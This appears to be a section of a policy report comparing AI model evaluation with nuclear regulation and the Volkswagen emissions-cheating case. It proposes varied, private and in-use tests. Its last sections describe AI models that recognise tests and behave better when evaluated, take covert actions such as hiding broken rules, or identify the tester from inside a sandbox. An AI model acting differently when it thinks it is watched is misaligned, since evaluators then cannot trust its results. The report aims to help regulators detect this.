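AI regulators could, with few changes, adopt the NRC's way of hiring contractors. Section 170A applies to people who develop a tool as well as those who use it, but the EU's rules may not. The EU AI Office could require the same disclosures from its contractors and subcontractors, and publish its reasons whenever it hires someone with a conflict.

The NRC's practice of recording dissent would also suit a testing institute. If evaluators disagree about whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because the test was poor, readers would learn more from a written objection and reply than from a single agreed conclusion.

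The NRC's slow pace would not suit AI. Its codes can remain useful for decades because the physics doesn't change, while new models can quickly make a test like Zero Energy too easy. An AI regulator could still have a contractor develop the parts that last longer, such as the evaluation framework, the sandbox and the system for storing results. For the test tasks, it could use an arrangement Travers proposed, in which an agency signs master contracts with several firms and then orders individual jobs without a new competition each time. That would probably be quicker than a tender like the EU's.

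Renewable approvals would also be useful, but an AI regulator could not wait five years between reviews. It might approve a company's use of a test only until the next major model release, then require evidence that the test can still measure what the new model can do.

Confirmatory analysis itself is harder to copy. The NRC can put a design's dimensions and materials into its own code and calculate what the reactor would do, because the laws of physics are public and the same for everyone. Nobody can reliably calculate an AI model's abilities from a description of how the company built it, so the regulator needs access to the model to run it. The NRC also depends on information from the applicant, but it can refuse a licence if the applicant withholds that information, which AISI and CAISI can't do.

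Unlike a reactor, an AI model might also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Regulators faced this problem with cars when Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to run more cleanly during official emissions tests.

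## The Volkswagen emissions test and the university team that exposed it

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution from American cars, had its own laboratory and could block a model from going on sale. Its tests still missed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, which began with the 2009 model year. A university team with a contract worth about $69,000 exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on the road.

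### How the EPA tested cars

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate to sell a model in the United States. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) explains that the carmaker tests its own cars and submits the results, with a list of any devices that change how the emission controls work. The EPA then chooses some cars, partly at random, and repeats the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. After the cars go on sale, carmakers must also test privately owned ones at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the EPA also tested cars at that stage, but only a few dozen a year.

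In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers that imitate the resistance of a road, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds called a driving cycle. The main cycle lasts about half an hour and represents city driving. Four others cover highway driving, aggressive driving, cold weather, and hot weather with the air conditioning on. Fixed cycles let the EPA repeat a carmaker's test exactly and hold every car to the same standard. But the regulations defining them are public, so a carmaker knows in advance how its car will be driven in the test.

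Nothing suggests that the EPA's staff wanted Volkswagen to pass. When the inspector general's auditors examined the programme in 2017 and 2018, they found no sign that anyone had pressed staff to approve a car improperly. The auditors did not cover the years before 2015, but none of the EPA's explanations for missing the fraud involves a conflict of interest. The agency said that diesels were too small a share of American cars to deserve special attention, that Volkswagen had hidden the software, and that the EPA had relied entirely on the standard test cycles.

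The auditors also interviewed outside experts, who agreed that the EPA had no clear warning sign. That seems generous to the agency, which had been catching carmakers with illegal devices since 1973, including Volkswagen in one of the early cases.

### What the software did

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise whether a car was being tested on rollers or driven on the road, according to the Justice Department. The engine's computer already received signals such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and the car emitted 10 to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the rules allowed. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and respiratory illness.

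Yacobucci notes that such software could give a diesel better performance or fuel economy than it would have with the emissions controls fully on. Testing more cars on the same cycles would not have exposed the software, because each car would have switched to the clean setting. The EPA's instruments were not at fault either, because the cars were clean while the agency was measuring them.

### The university's road tests

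The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hoped to show European legislators that diesel cars built to meet America's stricter limits on nitrogen oxides stayed clean in ordinary driving. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The ICCT was not looking for fraud. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the West Virginia University team's account, reports that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several optional parts, and received $69,387.

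The team had planned to work near its campus and in northern Florida, but moved to southern California to find suitable cars. The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, tested two of the three cars in its laboratory. In a presentation, the university's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines, and Emissions (2019) acknowledges that luck played a major part in the project. The move was probably the most important piece of luck, because without the laboratory results the team could not have shown that the same cars passed the official test.

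The team rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW from agencies and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner, so Volkswagen had no chance to prepare the cars. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team loaded each car with a portable system that measured its exhaust continuously as it drove. The team checked the system against the California laboratory's instruments and inspected the cars for faults.

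They then drove five routes, most of them twice. The table shows average nitrogen oxide emissions on each route as a multiple of the legal limit.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official city cycle, in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Los Angeles highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Central San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
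| Central San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |

The most telling result comes from a route in central Los Angeles that follows, with small changes, the streets regulators had used decades earlier to develop the official city test cycle. The Volkswagens easily passed the laboratory version of this drive but exceeded the emissions limit about twentyfold on the road.

The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady highway speed. An outsider who had tested only those stretches would have thought the car met the limit.

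Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and their report did not name the carmakers. They suggested innocent explanations for the Passat's results, such as a catalyst that was too small or a system that used the exhaust-cleaning fluid sparingly. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. They were right to be careful, since hard driving can push a car over the limit for ordinary reasons, as the BMW's result in the hills shows. American rules also did not require cars like these to meet the limit in road tests. The team had found a large anomaly but could not make Volkswagen explain it.

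### How California got an admission

The university published its results in May 2014. For months Volkswagen told the EPA and the California regulator that technical problems and unusual driving conditions explained the results. That December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem.

In May 2015 California's engineers began testing a Passat with the update to check the company's claim. The car was somewhat cleaner on the road but still far too dirty, and it now failed some of the official laboratory cycles as well. The engineers then created their own cycle, which repeated one part of the official city cycle. The car's emissions kept rising, even though its exhaust system was hot enough to clean them. Because this happened on rollers, Volkswagen could not blame hills, traffic or the weather.

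California showed Volkswagen its results in July. The company also needed certificates for its 2016 diesels, and both regulators made clear they would not grant them without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second setting for official tests. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives the number of American cars involved as about 590,000.

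The university's presentation credits the ICCT with starting the investigation and says that California "carried the torch". The two Volkswagens had passed in California's laboratory too in 2013, so owning a laboratory helped the state no more than it helped the EPA while both used the official cycle. The laboratory became useful once the engineers ran a test that Volkswagen had not prepared for. Even then, the company admitted the truth only when it stood to lose a year's diesel sales. Yacobucci adds that European governments did more of the testing before approval than the EPA did, and they missed the software too.

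Better use of existing data might have exposed the cars sooner. Roadside sensors in Colorado, which measure the exhaust of passing traffic, had recorded the Volkswagens' unusual emissions before the university's study, but nobody noticed until investigators went back to the data. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency used such data only occasionally because there was so much of it and its quality was uncertain.

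### What regulators changed

On 25 September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car in any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet. The EPA called this "special testing", which uses variations on the official test cycles, entirely new cycles, and portable equipment on the road. The California Air Resources Board announced a similar change in its *Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*.

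The new tests soon found more cheating. By early November they had produced evidence of illegal devices in larger diesels from Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using such a device in Jeeps and Ram trucks.

The EPA also kept its standard cycles, because a legal limit needs a test that produces the same result every time, and a surprise test can't easily do that. The special tests check whether the standard result can be trusted.

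The auditors wanted the EPA to explain the general scope of special testing to carmakers without revealing the methods. That leaves more room for surprise than the Federal Reserve has, now that it publishes even its draft scenarios. The auditors also recommended written procedures, so that the EPA would be less likely to drop the tests when money was short. This was a risk because the number of cars and applications had grown since 2012 while compliance staff had not.

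Europe also adopted road tests, requiring them for new models from September 2017. While the tests were still a proposal, Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, told European lawmakers that testing cars in use had to come with the power to act on the results, Fortune (2016) reported. California's experience supports his view.

### AI models that recognise a test

Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, says the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The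 same month, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding a broken rule, when they reasoned that they were being evaluated.

Volkswagen's software was built around the exact details of the official test and made cars pollute less during it. Keeping a test secret may not prevent AI models from doing something similar. In the British institute's work in 2026, one agent identified the institute from inside a sandbox. A model can also guess wrong, as Mythos 5 did when it took real people for part of a simulation, and it may behave worse when it mistakes a real situation for a test.

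For a regulator, this makes reassuring results less reliable than alarming ones. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network, so it had the skill to do so whether or not it recognised the test. But if a model refuses a dangerous request or leaves a tempting password alone, the tester can't be sure that it would do the same outside a test.

### When nobody programmed the deception

Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software was for, but an AI developer may neither intend its model to treat tests differently nor know that it does. Training rewards a model for doing well on tasks that often resemble tests, so the model can learn to behave well in test-like situations without learning to behave well everywhere.

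This weakens two of the EPA's defences. Carmakers have to disclose devices that alter the emission controls, but a developer can't disclose behaviour it hasn't noticed. Heavy fines may deter fraud, but not an accident of training. Investigators can also look for a hidden setting in a car's software, whereas a model has no line of code that makes it behave well during tests. But an honest developer has every reason to help find the problem, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

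American law defines an illegal device mainly by whether it weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving, and the EPA recognises that a carmaker can install one through poor design, without meaning to cheat. This approach would transfer well to AI. A regulator could require a developer to correct a large gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, without first proving that anyone intended it.

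### Private, varied and in-use tests

Private tests keep the questions out of a model's training data, but the model may still recognise an unfamiliar question as part of a test. A regulator that relies on secrecy alone could therefore repeat the EPA's mistake even if its questions never leak.

Varied tests are closer to what worked on Volkswagen. The university's evidence was strong because the same cars gave very different results in two settings. An AI tester could give a model the same task twice, once in an obvious test and once in a realistic copy of an office system, and treat a large difference in behaviour as a warning. The tester could also keep a familiar test running well past its usual end, as California's engineers did. Neither method is conclusive, because a model might recognise both versions as tests and behave well in each.

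Testing a model during real work avoids this weakness. A tester can easily open an ordinary customer account, much as the university rented its cars, and check that the public gets the same model and safeguards that the developer submitted for testing. To learn how the model behaves with other customers, the tester needs the developer's records, which contain private conversations and company secrets. The developer could run the regulator's software on those records and hand over only counts and anonymised examples, but someone independent would have to confirm that the developer had left nothing out. User reports could give a cheap early warning, like Colorado's roadside sensors, if someone had the job of reading them.

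In-use testing also finds a fault only after people have started using the product. That was tolerable for cars, which do their damage gradually and can go back to a dealer for repair. It would be too late for a model that had helped someone make a pathogen, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For dangers like these, regulators still have to rely mainly on tests before release and make those tests hard to recognise.
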